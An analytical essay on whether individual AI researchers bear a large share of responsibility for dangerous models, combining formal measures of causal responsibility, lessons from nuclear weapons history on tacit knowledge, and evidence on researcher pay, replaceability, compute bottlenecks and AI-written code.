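A contributor is decisive if the outcome would not have occurred without her, given what the others did. In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern turned this yes-or-no property into a matter of degree. A person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on her. If she was not a cause of the outcome, it is 0.

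Suppose a candidate wins a vote by 11 to 0. No voter was decisive, because the candidate would still have won by 10 to 1. But if five voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6 to 5, and any remaining supporter could have reversed it. So k, the number of votes that must change before a remaining supporter's vote is decisive, is 5, and each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), or 1/6. If the result had been 6 to 5, each of the six winning voters would have a degree of 1, and each of the five losing voters a degree of 0.

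These numbers add up to nearly 2 in the first vote and to 6 in the second, so they aren't shares. In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), a later restatement, Halpern warns that the degree of responsibility does not behave like a probability, although it always lies between 0 and 1.

The formula is easy to apply to a project in which n people take part and any m of them would have been enough. For one person to be decisive, all the spare people have to drop out first, and there are n − m of them. Each person's degree is therefore

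1/(n − m + 1).

Each person's degree of responsibility depends on how many contributors the project could have spared. If 300 people build a model that 250 could have built, there are 50 to spare, and each person's degree is 1/51. It would also be 1/51 in a project of half a million people with 50 to spare. If 100,000 people build a bomb that 90,000 could have built, each person's degree is 1/10,001. If the work needs every contributor, each has a degree of 1, whether there are 300 of them or 100,000.

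This formula depends on spare capacity, and headcount matters only as a clue to it, though it may be a fairly good one. If every organisation had a tenth of its people to spare, a team of 300 would give each member 1/31 and a workforce of 100,000 would give each 1/10,001, so a defender of the second step could say that small teams usually have less spare capacity. The bomb's builders seem to have been easy to do without, since Hanford supplied the Army's plutonium despite losing a fifth of its construction workers every month.

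Those labourers had replacements who were not yet on the payroll, and the formula is less clear about such people. Chockler and Halpern discuss a similar case in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. One version of the calculation holds fixed that Billy's rock did not hit the bottle, which makes Suzy decisive and gives her a degree of 1. Someone could object that it is unreasonable to hold this fixed, because Billy's aim was perfect. The calculation then has to suppose that Billy never threw, which counts as one change and gives Suzy a degree of 1/2.

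If Anna joins the three on the platform while the fifth rescuer waits nearby, her degree of responsibility is likewise 1 or 1/2, depending on whether the fifth rescuer is counted. So the formula cannot determine how far a researcher's possible replacements reduce her responsibility, because whoever applies it must first decide whether to count them.

Chockler and Halpern define a person's degree of blame as the average of the degrees of responsibility she might turn out to have, weighted by how likely she thought each one was before she acted. Suppose one marksman in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, the others have blanks, and nobody knows who has which. After the prisoner dies, the marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0. But if each thought all ten were equally likely to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

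Suppose a researcher is sure that her laboratory, with her help, will finish a dangerous model. She thinks there is a one in five chance that the laboratory needs her to finish it, and that otherwise it could lose 50 other people before it needed her. Her degree of blame for the model is 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 1/51, or about 0.22, nearly all of which comes from the possibility that she is needed. If she had sincerely but carelessly put that possibility at zero, her degree of blame would be below 0.02. For this reason, Chockler and Halpern allow the calculation to use what a person should have known. Their example is a doctor who prescribes a drug without checking the patient's blood pressure, although the danger is well documented.

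### Shares for people who are not alike

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, gives contributors shares that add up to 1. The calculation covers every order in which the contributors could join the group one at a time. In each order, the contributor whose arrival first makes the group able to succeed gets all the credit. Her Shapley value is the fraction of orders in which she gets the credit.

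If N contributors are interchangeable, each is equally likely to arrive at the crucial point, so each has a Shapley value of 1/N. In a team of 300, that is 1/300, whether the work needs 250 people or all 300. The Shapley value therefore gives the same answer here as the share-of-the-total view, and it would mislead Anna in the same way if she used it to decide where to go.

The result is different when one person has a skill that the others lack. Suppose a project needs one particular expert and any 50 of 100 interchangeable workers. The expert gets the credit whenever at least 50 workers arrive before her. The number of workers ahead of her is equally likely to be any of the 101 values from 0 to 100, and 51 of those are 50 or more. Her value is therefore 51/101, slightly more than half. The workers divide the remaining 50/101 equally, about 0.005 each, which is roughly a hundredth of her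 value.

Now suppose the project needs all 100 workers. The expert gets the credit only if she arrives last, so her value falls to 1/101, the same as each worker's. She is as skilled and as hard to replace as before, but every worker is now equally necessary. Scarce expertise gives someone a large share only if the project can succeed without some of the other workers.

The number of workers has little effect on the expert's value. With 10 workers, any 5 of whom are enough, her value is 6/11, or about 0.55. With 10,000 workers, any 5,000 of whom are enough, it is less than a tenth lower, at just above 0.50. Adding a second expert who could replace the first has a much larger effect. In a project with 100 workers, any 50 of whom are enough, it lowers the first expert's value by three quarters, leaving each expert with 13/101, or about 0.13.

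On this measure, an irreplaceable physicist in a project of 10,000 people has about 150 times the share of an interchangeable researcher in a team of 300. So the claim that fewer contributors each play a larger part is true only if the contributors are alike, or if a smaller group also has fewer people to spare. A defender of concentration would do better to drop the headcount and say that the harder a contributor is to do without, the larger her part. Whether AI researchers are hard to do without is then a question for the argument's third step, about scarce know-how.

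Shares of responsibility that add up to the whole are useful in law. Under the usual legal test for causation, an act caused a harm if the harm would not have happened but for that act. This test fails when several acts were each enough to cause the harm. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) applies the Shapley value to such cases. If Suzy's and Billy's rocks hit a $100 bottle at the same instant, and either rock alone would have broken it, then neither person is a cause under the but-for test, but each would pay $50 under the Shapley value.

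However, Chockler and Halpern cite a standard principle of American law that a defendant's responsibility does not decrease merely because somebody else also caused the injury. If Billy is broke, the bottle's owner can recover the full $100 from Suzy. The owner cannot recover $200 from the two of them, so the total compensation is fixed even though each is liable for all of it.

### Rival measures

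Braham and van Hees propose a way to measure degrees of causation. They start from three walkers who find a jogger trapped under a fallen tree. Any two walkers could lift the trunk, but all three do. None of them was necessary for the rescue, but each was a necessary member of a pair that was sufficient for it, so each counts as a cause under Porter and colleagues' test. In other cases, one person may be a necessary member of more such groups than another, and counting those groups measures how much each person contributed causally.

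Suppose a job needs one expert and any two of three workers. Four groups could do it: the expert with any of the three pairs of workers, or the expert with all three. The expert is necessary in all four groups. Each worker is necessary in only two, because no single worker is necessary when all three are present. Dividing each person's count by the total of 10 gives the expert a share of 2/5 and each worker 1/5. The Shapley value gives the expert 1/2 and each worker 1/6.

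The table applies all the measures to the larger examples.

| Person | Equal shares | Chockler and Halpern | Shapley value | Braham and van Hees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 300 alike, 50 to spare | 1/300 | 1/51 | 1/300 | 1/300 |
| One of 300 alike, none to spare | 1/300 | 1 | 1/300 | 1/300 |
| One of 100,000 alike, 10,000 to spare | 1/100,000 | 1/10,001 | 1/100,000 | 1/100,000 |
| The expert, with 50 of 100 workers to spare | 1/101 | 1 | 51/101 | about 0.12 |
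| One of those 100 workers | 1/101 | 1/51 | about 0.005 | about 0.009 |
| Expert or worker, no workers to spare | 1/101 | 1 | 1/101 | 1/101 |

The expert's contribution is 51 times a worker's on Chockler and Halpern's measure, 102 times on the Shapley value and about 14 times on Braham and van Hees's measure. She ranks first on all three, but how many times more responsible she is depends mostly on the choice of formula.

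Baron, Beebee and three colleagues (2025) argue in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* that trying to measure causal shares is a mistake, because causation between particular events does not come in degrees. They find it plausible that general causes differ in strength, as when smoking is a stronger cause of heart disease than obesity is, but who did more to build one bomb or one model is a question about particular events. They survey at least seven measures of degrees of causation and find that these generally rely on something else that comes in degrees, such as probability or distance in time. When lightning starts a forest fire, oxygen is more nearly necessary than the lightning, since a careless smoker might have started the fire anyway but nothing would have burned without oxygen. The lightning is more nearly sufficient, because forests are full of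 oxygen and seldom burn. They see no principled way to decide which was more of a cause.

The same conflict affects small teams. If the bottle had been so thick that breaking it took both rocks, Chockler and Halpern's formula would give Suzy and Billy a responsibility of 1 each, compared with 1/2 when either rock was enough. Yet a person could just as well feel that each of them did more when either rock was enough, and only half of what was needed when the bottle was thick. A researcher in a team of 300 with nobody to spare is in the same position as Suzy with the thick bottle. The work would have failed without her, but she did only a small part of it.

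### Whether the numbers measure blame

Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave intentions and the other actions available to a person out of their definitions, and they don't claim to measure moral blame. They have no doubt that President Truman was partly responsible, in their sense, for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they say that judging whether he acted reprehensibly would also require looking at his alternatives. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for what they measure.

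The size of a contribution matters little in Chockler and Halpern's formula for degrees of responsibility, as one of their own examples shows. Two people leave garbage on a porch that can hold at most 999 pounds. One leaves 900 pounds and the other leaves 100, and the porch collapses. Chockler and Halpern give each person a degree of 1/2, though by their own formula both should get 1, since the porch would have held either load alone. The two degrees are equal in both cases, and Chockler and Halpern admit that the person who left 900 pounds seems more responsible. A machinist who made an essential part of a bomb and a physicist who designed the whole bomb would also get equal degrees if neither had a substitute.

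They also compare a voter whose side wins 1 to 0 with one whose side wins 100 to 99. Both voters are decisive and have a degree of responsibility of 1, but the second may feel that her responsibility is more diffuse. The Shapley value, calculated for the winning side alone, would give 1 to the first and 1/100 to the second. These values match the feeling, which is evidence of diffusion, but Zimmerman and Ludwig dispute whether the second voter really is less responsible.

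Ludwig's gang is a harder test. If nine men are just enough to kill their victim, each has a degree of responsibility of 1 on Chockler and Halpern's formula. If a tenth man joins in, the degree falls to 1/2 for all ten, and each man's Shapley value falls from 1/9 to 1/10. Neither change reflects anything that would make the original nine less guilty. They have the same intention and strike the same blows, and the victim still dies.

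People can also differ in blame when these formulas give them equal scores. Baron and colleagues describe a crash between a driver who is texting and one who is watching the road carefully. If the crash required both cars, both drivers were decisive, and each has a Shapley value of 1/2. The texting driver is plainly more to blame because of how he was driving, which none of these formulas includes.

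Baron and colleagues therefore suggest treating causation as a yes-or-no matter and comparing how much each person caused. In an example they take from the philosopher Carolina Sartorio, three people each release ten litres of toxic liquid into a lake. All of the first person's liquid pollutes the water, all of the second's evaporates, and only a drop of the third's gets in. We can explain why the first is more to blame than the third by saying that he caused more pollution, without also saying that he was more of a cause.

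Responsibility for polluting a lake can be divided among the polluters because each one's share can be measured in litres. Contributions to a bomb or an AI model can't be measured that way, but one could still ask how many weeks sooner it was ready, or how much more dangerous it was, because of one person's work. The answers could differ greatly between two researchers in the same team of 300, even if both made decisive contributions and knew exactly what they were building.

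## Whether scarce know-how makes researchers hard to replace

The third step of the argument for concentration is that AI researchers' know-how is scarce and largely tacit, so a company that loses a researcher cannot simply hire a replacement and hand over instructions.

A person can be hard for one group to replace and easy for another. Suppose the best programmer on a team of five moves to a rival company. Her team may lose months of work. Her old company may lose only a few weeks, because it can transfer someone from another team. The field may lose nothing, because she continues the same work at the rival. Evidence that her team cannot replace her therefore doesn't show that her company cannot, or that AI would develop more slowly without her.

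### Skills that people cannot write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi, who made the idea of tacit knowledge well known, summed it up in 1966 by writing that "we can know more than we can tell." Most people who can ride a bicycle could not say exactly how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride by reading out a list of instructions, as the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi pointed out in a newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*

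Scientists depend on such skills too. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. Other laboratories had detailed instructions from its designers, but could not get their own lasers to work until they had exchanged visits with a laboratory that had succeeded, or worked closely with its staff. Even the designers did not know exactly which of their actions made the laser work, so they could not write them all down.

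MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that designing nuclear weapons also takes tacit knowledge. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, according to the version reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). The designers simulated explosions with computer programs up to a million lines long, but said that even the best programs left out major parts of the physics. They relied on what they called judgment, a feel for which results to trust and for how a weapon would respond to ageing or a change of temperature. One designer had tried to write all of this down in a classified textbook and failed, because "it's too dynamic."

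A recruit with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become a useful weapons designer and perhaps ten to learn the job fully, working beside senior designers who checked the results. One interviewee said the United States had about fifty good designers in the late 1980s, and another said about seventy. Some estimates of the number of elite AI researchers are similarly small.

MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could be lost. Textbooks of nuclear physics would survive a long ban on nuclear weapons, but the designers would retire and die. If nobody designed or made a weapon for about two generations, later physicists would have to rediscover much of the skill by trial and error, even if they had the old diagrams.

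The designers had reasons to stress how special their judgment was. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that some of their testimony was part of a campaign against a nuclear test ban, and that their occupation was under threat. The United States did stop testing, but its laboratories still trained a new generation of designers, using supercomputers and underground experiments that stopped short of a nuclear explosion. Senior managers still say that the weapons' reliability rests on expert judgment, according to the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. The skill seems to have survived because the laboratories kept paying people to learn it.

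Attempts to copy the first bombs provide evidence that doesn't depend on what designers say about themselves. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed diagram and description of the plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project had taken. Some of that time went into creating a plutonium industry, but Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, also said that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the number of experiments his team had to do. Britain's own attempt at a copy took five years. It had sent more than twenty people to Los Alamos during the war, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that could hold molten plutonium.

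The need for tacit knowledge delayed newcomers by a few years but did not stop them from building the bomb. Britain and the Soviet Union both succeeded, the Soviet Union without a single veteran of the Manhattan Project on its team. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, which counts against the idea that the skill could exist only where it began. In the Nth Country Experiment, which the magazine Nautilus describes, an American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the bomb, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their difficulties in building theirs.

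### The machinist's tacit knowledge

Many of those difficulties lay in practical work like Byers's. In 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, the future director of Los Alamos, thought that three experienced physicists and about three younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems of the bomb. MacKenzie and Spinardi put the laboratory's technical staff less than three years later at around 3,000, a higher figure than Wellerstein's. The physicists had expected the military to supply a suitable gun for firing two pieces of uranium together, but they ended up designing most of it themselves. The Soviet scientists knew so little about mass production that in 1948 an experienced mechanical engineer had to join them as Khariton's deputy. In Britain, women on the production line practised and perfected newly invented ways of making the detonation circuits.

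Machining was one of these skills. Designers calculate with perfect spheres, but every real sphere has small wobbles on its surface, so the quality of a weapon depends on the machinist who makes it. MacKenzie and Spinardi found that this was still partly true after computers began to control the machine tools. For one later warhead, workers had to remove all the oxide from a metal surface before adding another layer, and they could judge when the surface was clean better by eye than with any instrument.

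The argument for concentration therefore has to allow that machinists had tacit knowledge too. Byers had a skill that he could not have fully written down, and the Army sent recruiters to find people with it. He was easier to replace than a physicist because a great many Americans had learned the same trade. Tacit knowledge doesn't make someone hard to replace if most people have it, as with riding a bicycle.

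The third step requires know-how to be scarce. Tacitness matters because it prolongs a shortage. An employer cannot end the shortage by printing a manual and has to wait while newcomers learn from people who already have the skill.

### What AI researchers know

Much of the know-how in frontier AI lies in judging which experiments to run. AI companies spend most of their computing budgets on experiments, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. A change that improves a small model may do nothing for one a hundred times larger, and testing it at full size is expensive. A researcher with a hundred ideas and enough chips to test ten has to guess which ten are worth testing. People in the field call the ability to guess well "research taste".

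Researchers also have to diagnose training runs that go wrong. A run can last for months, and the model's errors may suddenly increase partway through. The cause might be a faulty chip, a batch of corrupted text, a programming mistake or a setting that worked for a smaller model. Thousands of expensive chips may stand idle while the team looks for the cause. Someone who has seen the same pattern before may recognise it within an hour. Scaling a model up takes similar experience, because some problems appear only when tens of thousands of chips work together.

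Less of the know-how in AI is tacit than in the weapons laboratories. A training run produces code, settings and detailed records, which the company keeps when a researcher leaves. AI researchers can also gain experience faster. Nuclear tests were few and costly, and each explosion destroyed the instruments closest to it, so designers often could not tell why a bomb had performed as it did. An AI researcher can run small experiments every day and inspect the model afterwards. The largest training runs are more like nuclear tests, since few people have ever led one.

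### What high pay shows

Companies pay top researchers as though they were very scarce. *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能* (钟, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT168, cites reports of packages worth up to $300 million over four years. It also warns that such numbers are inflated, and notes that Meta's chief technology officer and the researchers concerned denied stories of $100 million signing bonuses. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about $350,000 a year. If the $300 million figure is even roughly right, one top researcher costs as much per year as about 200 junior ones.

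Pay in China is much lower, but companies there also compete intensely for staff. More than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's big internet companies within a year, and the best-paid specialists received about $2.8 million a year, according to ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026). ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, lost nearly 70 specialists from Seed, the unit that builds its main models, and about 30 of them went to its competitor Tencent.

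In June 2026 Google lost two of its most prominent researchers within a week (Southern, 2026, *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*). Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on Google's Gemini models, went to OpenAI. John Jumper, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, went to Anthropic.

Pay this high is good evidence that employers cannot find equally able people for less. No company would pay one researcher $75 million a year if a hundred others could do the same work for $1 million.

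However, a researcher's price reflects what she is worth to one employer in a race, which may be far more than she adds to the field. Suppose two companies are competing for a $2 billion contract that will go to whichever finishes its model first. Company B will finish on June 15. Company A will finish on June 22, or on June 8 if it hires a certain researcher. She is worth almost $2 billion to Company A, but with her help the world gets such a model only a week sooner. Company B would pay just as much to keep her away from Company A, even if she did no work.

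An employer may also be paying for what a recruit learned in her last job. Apple is suing OpenAI, which employs more than 400 former Apple staff, and alleges that OpenAI used Apple's internal codenames to get confidential information out of job candidates, according to Axios. Each time an employer pays for what a recruit learned elsewhere, that know-how may become a little less scarce.

High pay may not last, either. Axios reports that some researchers think they have limited time left to earn a premium for their expertise, because they expect AI systems to take over more of the work. That gives them good reason to sell their skills now, which may explain some of the movement between companies.

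### How quickly competitors catch up

AI companies that fell behind have often caught up within months. If only a few people could do the work, companies without them would stay behind for much longer. After OpenAI released o1, the first model trained to reason at length before answering, several companies produced their own reasoning models within months, some with several times less computing power. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, although little information about it was public.

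Epoch AI suggests several ways this happens. Researchers gossip, change jobs and reconstruct methods from what a company has published. Knowing that something is possible encourages competitors to put more effort into it. A company can also train its model on the answers of a competitor's model, which transfers some of the ability without anyone having to learn how the competitor produced it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make it possible to measure the delay. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) compared each of these models with the first publicly available closed model to match its score on an index of ability. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the model's weights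 in November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other estimates are mostly a little higher. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months on its index, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, gives a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, which developers cannot see in advance. Open-weight models may therefore be further behind than their public scores suggest. Raschka also notes that the closed companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

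The gap may be wider still for particular abilities. In May 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei estimated that China was six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Anthropic sells closed models in competition with the Chinese developers, so he is not a neutral judge. But even a year is short compared with the four years the Soviet Union needed to copy a bomb from a diagram.

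Differences in computing power probably account for some of the delay. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. It considers computing power the biggest factor in which companies can compete at the frontier. If so, the gap in know-how would explain only part of the few months by which the open-weight models trail.

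The skill can be scarce even if the delay is short. Moonshot has scarce researchers of its own, and a recruiter quoted by ChinaTechNews thinks only about a dozen companies in China can keep spending heavily on training models from scratch. The delay shows that several groups can do the work, so no single group is indispensable. A company with money and chips but no experienced researchers might take much longer.

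We also can't tell from the delay how fast AI would advance if the leaders stopped. Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, a newsletter article about an earlier Moonshot model, attributes that model's success to scaling up known areas such as data, algorithms and architecture. Moonshot could see what was working elsewhere. If the leading American companies lost their researchers tomorrow, Moonshot might match their current models within months, but after that it would have to work out for itself how to improve on them.

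Copying other developers' methods still takes skill. Epoch AI points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI spend much more on experiments than on their final training runs, so they still have to find out what works even with borrowed methods. Khariton had to do the same even with Fuchs's diagram.

### What happens when people leave

Several AI companies have lost leading researchers and continued to advance. Meta released Llama 2 in 2023 despite losing researchers who left to found the French company Mistral, a departure the newsletter SemiAnalysis calls "the Mistral exodus". Thinking Machines, which Mira Murati started after leaving OpenAI, lost four co-founders within a year and still released Inkling, a model with 975 billion parameters that Dubach describes in *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*. By 钟's count, nine of OpenAI's eleven founding members had left by August 2026. Yet in July OpenAI's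 GPT-5.6 Sol was one of only two models ahead of Kimi K3 on one leading index, along with Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to Interconnects.

These cases don't show what the companies would have achieved if everyone had stayed. People who leave after several years have also had time to teach their colleagues, so some of their tacit knowledge stays. The departures may still have hurt the companies. Research programmes depend on trust and on teams that stay together, and Axios reports that frequent departures can interrupt projects and unsettle the people who remain.

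Economists have measured such losses more carefully in academic science. Comparing a team's output before and after a resignation can mislead, because people often leave when a project is already going badly. Unexpected deaths avoid this problem because they are unrelated to the state of the work. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008) followed the coauthors of 112 eminent academics who died suddenly and prematurely. The coauthors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by only 5 to 8% on average, but it did not recover.

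When an eminent scientist died, her collaborators lost someone valuable, but her field did better. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, by Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, compares the small research areas in which eminent life scientists were working when they died with similar areas whose stars lived. The study covered 452 deaths, according to Inside Higher Ed. The dead scientists' collaborators published less in these areas, but newcomers published more, and their papers were disproportionately likely to be highly cited. The economists think outsiders had been reluctant to challenge a leader while she was alive.

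Another group of studies uses the Nazi government's dismissal of more than 1,000 scientists, most of them Jewish, between 1933 and 1940. Some university departments lost many people and others lost none, for reasons unrelated to how well their research was going. The economist Fabian Waldinger compared these departments in *Peer effects in science*, using data on physicists, chemists and mathematicians at all German universities from 1925 to 1938. He found no evidence that professors became less productive when they lost good colleagues from their own department. In another version of *Peer Effects in Science*, he reported that losing co-authors mattered much more. PhD students did much worse in departments that had lost good professors.

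The last of these findings is directly relevant to tacit knowledge, since students have the greatest need to learn by working beside someone. An established professor can learn from a network of people elsewhere. If an AI company lost its best researchers, the worst damage might therefore be that they no longer trained its junior researchers, and that damage would take years to appear.

The dismissals did hurt departments as a whole. Waldinger (2012), in *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, compared them with the destruction of university buildings by Allied bombing. Losing 10% of its scientific talent reduced a department's output by 0.21 standard deviations in the short run, about four times as much as losing 10% of its facilities. The departments rebuilt their facilities, but the effect of losing the scientists persisted. This is consistent with the finding that the remaining professors worked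 about as well as before, since the department still lost the work of those it had dismissed and apparently could not hire people as good.

German universities lost much more than science did, because many of the scientists continued their work abroad. Clarivate, a company that compiles data on research, notes that their influence went with them to the United States, England and other countries. Hans Bethe lost his post at the University of Tübingen in 1933 and later led the theoretical division at Los Alamos.

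Shazeer's move from Google to OpenAI resembles Bethe's emigration, because his skill stayed in the field. A researcher who gives up AI altogether is more like one of the scientists who died. The studies of those deaths suggest that her collaborators would suffer a lasting but fairly small loss, and that other people would take up the work. The comparison is imperfect because a newcomer to an area of biology needs a laboratory and a grant, whereas a newcomer to frontier AI needs billions of dollars' worth of computing, so far fewer outsiders could take a star's place. Replacements in biology also had years to appear, but a few months can decide a race between AI companies.

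How much this matters for responsibility depends on the outcome. If a company releases a model with a dangerous flaw that only one researcher there could have found, what matters is whether her team or company could have replaced her, and the third step of the argument is often plausible. It matters little that someone at a competitor could have found the flaw too. But the superintelligence that Coxon warned of could come from any of several companies, so a researcher's know-how gives her a large part in it only if she would be hard to replace across the whole field. Competitors catch up quickly, which suggests that this is true of few researchers. Whether being replaceable would excuse her is a separate moral question.

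## How much one researcher changes the outcome

The fourth step of the argument for concentration is that each researcher changes the outcome a good deal. Leverage is how much one person's work changes the pace of the whole project or its character, meaning what the company builds and how safely. An engineer who makes training runs 5% faster has leverage over pace. A colleague who persuades the company to leave dangerous virology papers out of the training data has leverage over character, even if the model's release date stays the same.

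### The 10,000x researcher

An old Silicon Valley saying is that the best software engineers are ten times as good as the average one. In a late 2023 tweet quoted by Gulf Times, Sam Altman wrote, "sure 10x engineers are cool but damn those 10,000x engineer/researchers". He didn't say what he was measuring, but the old saying is about how much work people get done, so he probably meant pace.

This example uses invented numbers. Suppose a team has 300 members, and its pace is the sum of their contributions. Maya contributes ten units and everyone else contributes one, so she supplies 10/309 of the total, a little over 3%. If she leaves and the company takes three months to fill her post, the team loses about 3% of 91 days, or roughly three days of progress. If her successor contributes eight units, the team then loses another 2/309 of its original progress, or about 2.4 days a year.

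A three-month absence by an average member of Maya's team would delay the project by about seven hours. The same absence by an average worker among the couple of thousand people at Los Alamos would have delayed that project by about an hour. Maya therefore affects her project's pace roughly 65 times as much as that worker did. Her ability accounts for a factor of ten, and the smaller team for a factor of only about six and a half.

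If Maya were worth 10,000 average members, she would supply 97% of the team's progress, and the team would slow to less than a thirtieth of its former pace if she left. OpenAI does not seem to have slowed anywhere near that much, even after most of its founders left.

Salaries aren't evidence of such a large multiple either. Gulf Times reports that Google DeepMind offered top researchers $20 million a year, about 37 times the roughly $542,000 in salary and shares that top engineers at big technology companies averaged at the time. A researcher who did the work of 10,000 of those engineers would be worth more than $5 billion a year at their average pay.

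Altman's remark makes more sense if he meant ideas that other people can use. If Maya finds a way to make everyone in her team 10% more productive, the gain equals hiring about 31 average members. Her colleagues also keep the idea after she leaves, so the output lost in her absence understates what she has already contributed. But ideas with a very large effect are rare. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes most progress in AI as incremental, with years between breakthroughs such as the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. Someone might be a 10,000x researcher in the month she has such an idea, but she is unlikely to be one for her whole career.

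### When computing power is the bottleneck

When a team has more good ideas than chips to test them on, another researcher adds little, because any new ideas just join the queue. How much the team loses if Maya leaves therefore depends on how well people and computing power can substitute for each other.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, using spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They measured this by the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its ratio of computing to labour when labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing. If the elasticity is above 1, the two are substitutes, and plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other. If it is below 1, they are complements,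 and at zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the company also buys more computing power.

Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies bought far more of it per employee. Whitfill and Wu use this to estimate an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes people and chips good substitutes. But researchers may need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best ones, and those models kept growing, so an experiment of that size became more expensive even relative to wages. When Whitfill and Wu allow for this, the estimate drops to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would make people and large experiments perfect complements.

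Neither estimate is very secure. Both rest on only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for how much computing each company used for research. Based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024, they assumed it was always a third of what the company used for training. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong if the true fraction changed over time. The first estimate fell to 0.89, slightly on the side of complements, when they calculated the price of computing differently, though they describe the result as similar. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, a later economic model, does not resolve the uncertainty, because its 2026 analysis leaves out bottlenecks in computing for experiments.

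Whitfill and Wu also treat all researchers as equally able, so their results cannot show how much an exceptional one matters. If computing is the bottleneck, her colleagues will probably use the chips she leaves behind, and her absence may delay the work by less than three days. Chips at OpenAI shifted to other work in this way in August 2026, when new security rules restricted work on its Astra models. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the computing allocated to experiments with those models fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the freed computing went to other models.

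But a shortage of chips also makes research taste more valuable. Suppose Maya's team can run 100 experiments a month. One in ten of her colleagues' experiments leads to an improvement, compared with three in ten of hers. If she chooses ten of the 100, the team finds 12 improvements a month with her and ten without her. If her position is vacant for three months, the team loses a sixth of its progress over that time, or about 15 days' work. If she gets only an equal share of the chips, enough for a third of an experiment a month, the team loses about 14 hours' work.

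A researcher's influence therefore depends on how much computing power the company lets her use, as well as on her judgement. Researchers seem to know this. Noam Brown, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, told Reuters he joined the company because it would put people and computing power behind his work, although it was not his best financial offer.

### AI systems that do the research

AI agents, models that can run code and work through tasks on their own, now do much of what researchers and engineers used to do by hand. In September 2026, Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's new code. In the third quarter, the company's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024. Both figures come from Anthropic's filing to sell shares, which Infobae covered in October 2026 (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*).

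Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of the whole process its model, Claude, leads. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, puts the figure at 26% for August, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of it from a broad request, under human supervision. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) points out that the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

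The median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October 2026, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). Over 250 working days, $2,400 a day comes to $600,000, considerably more than a junior research scientist earns in a year. Top researchers use up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

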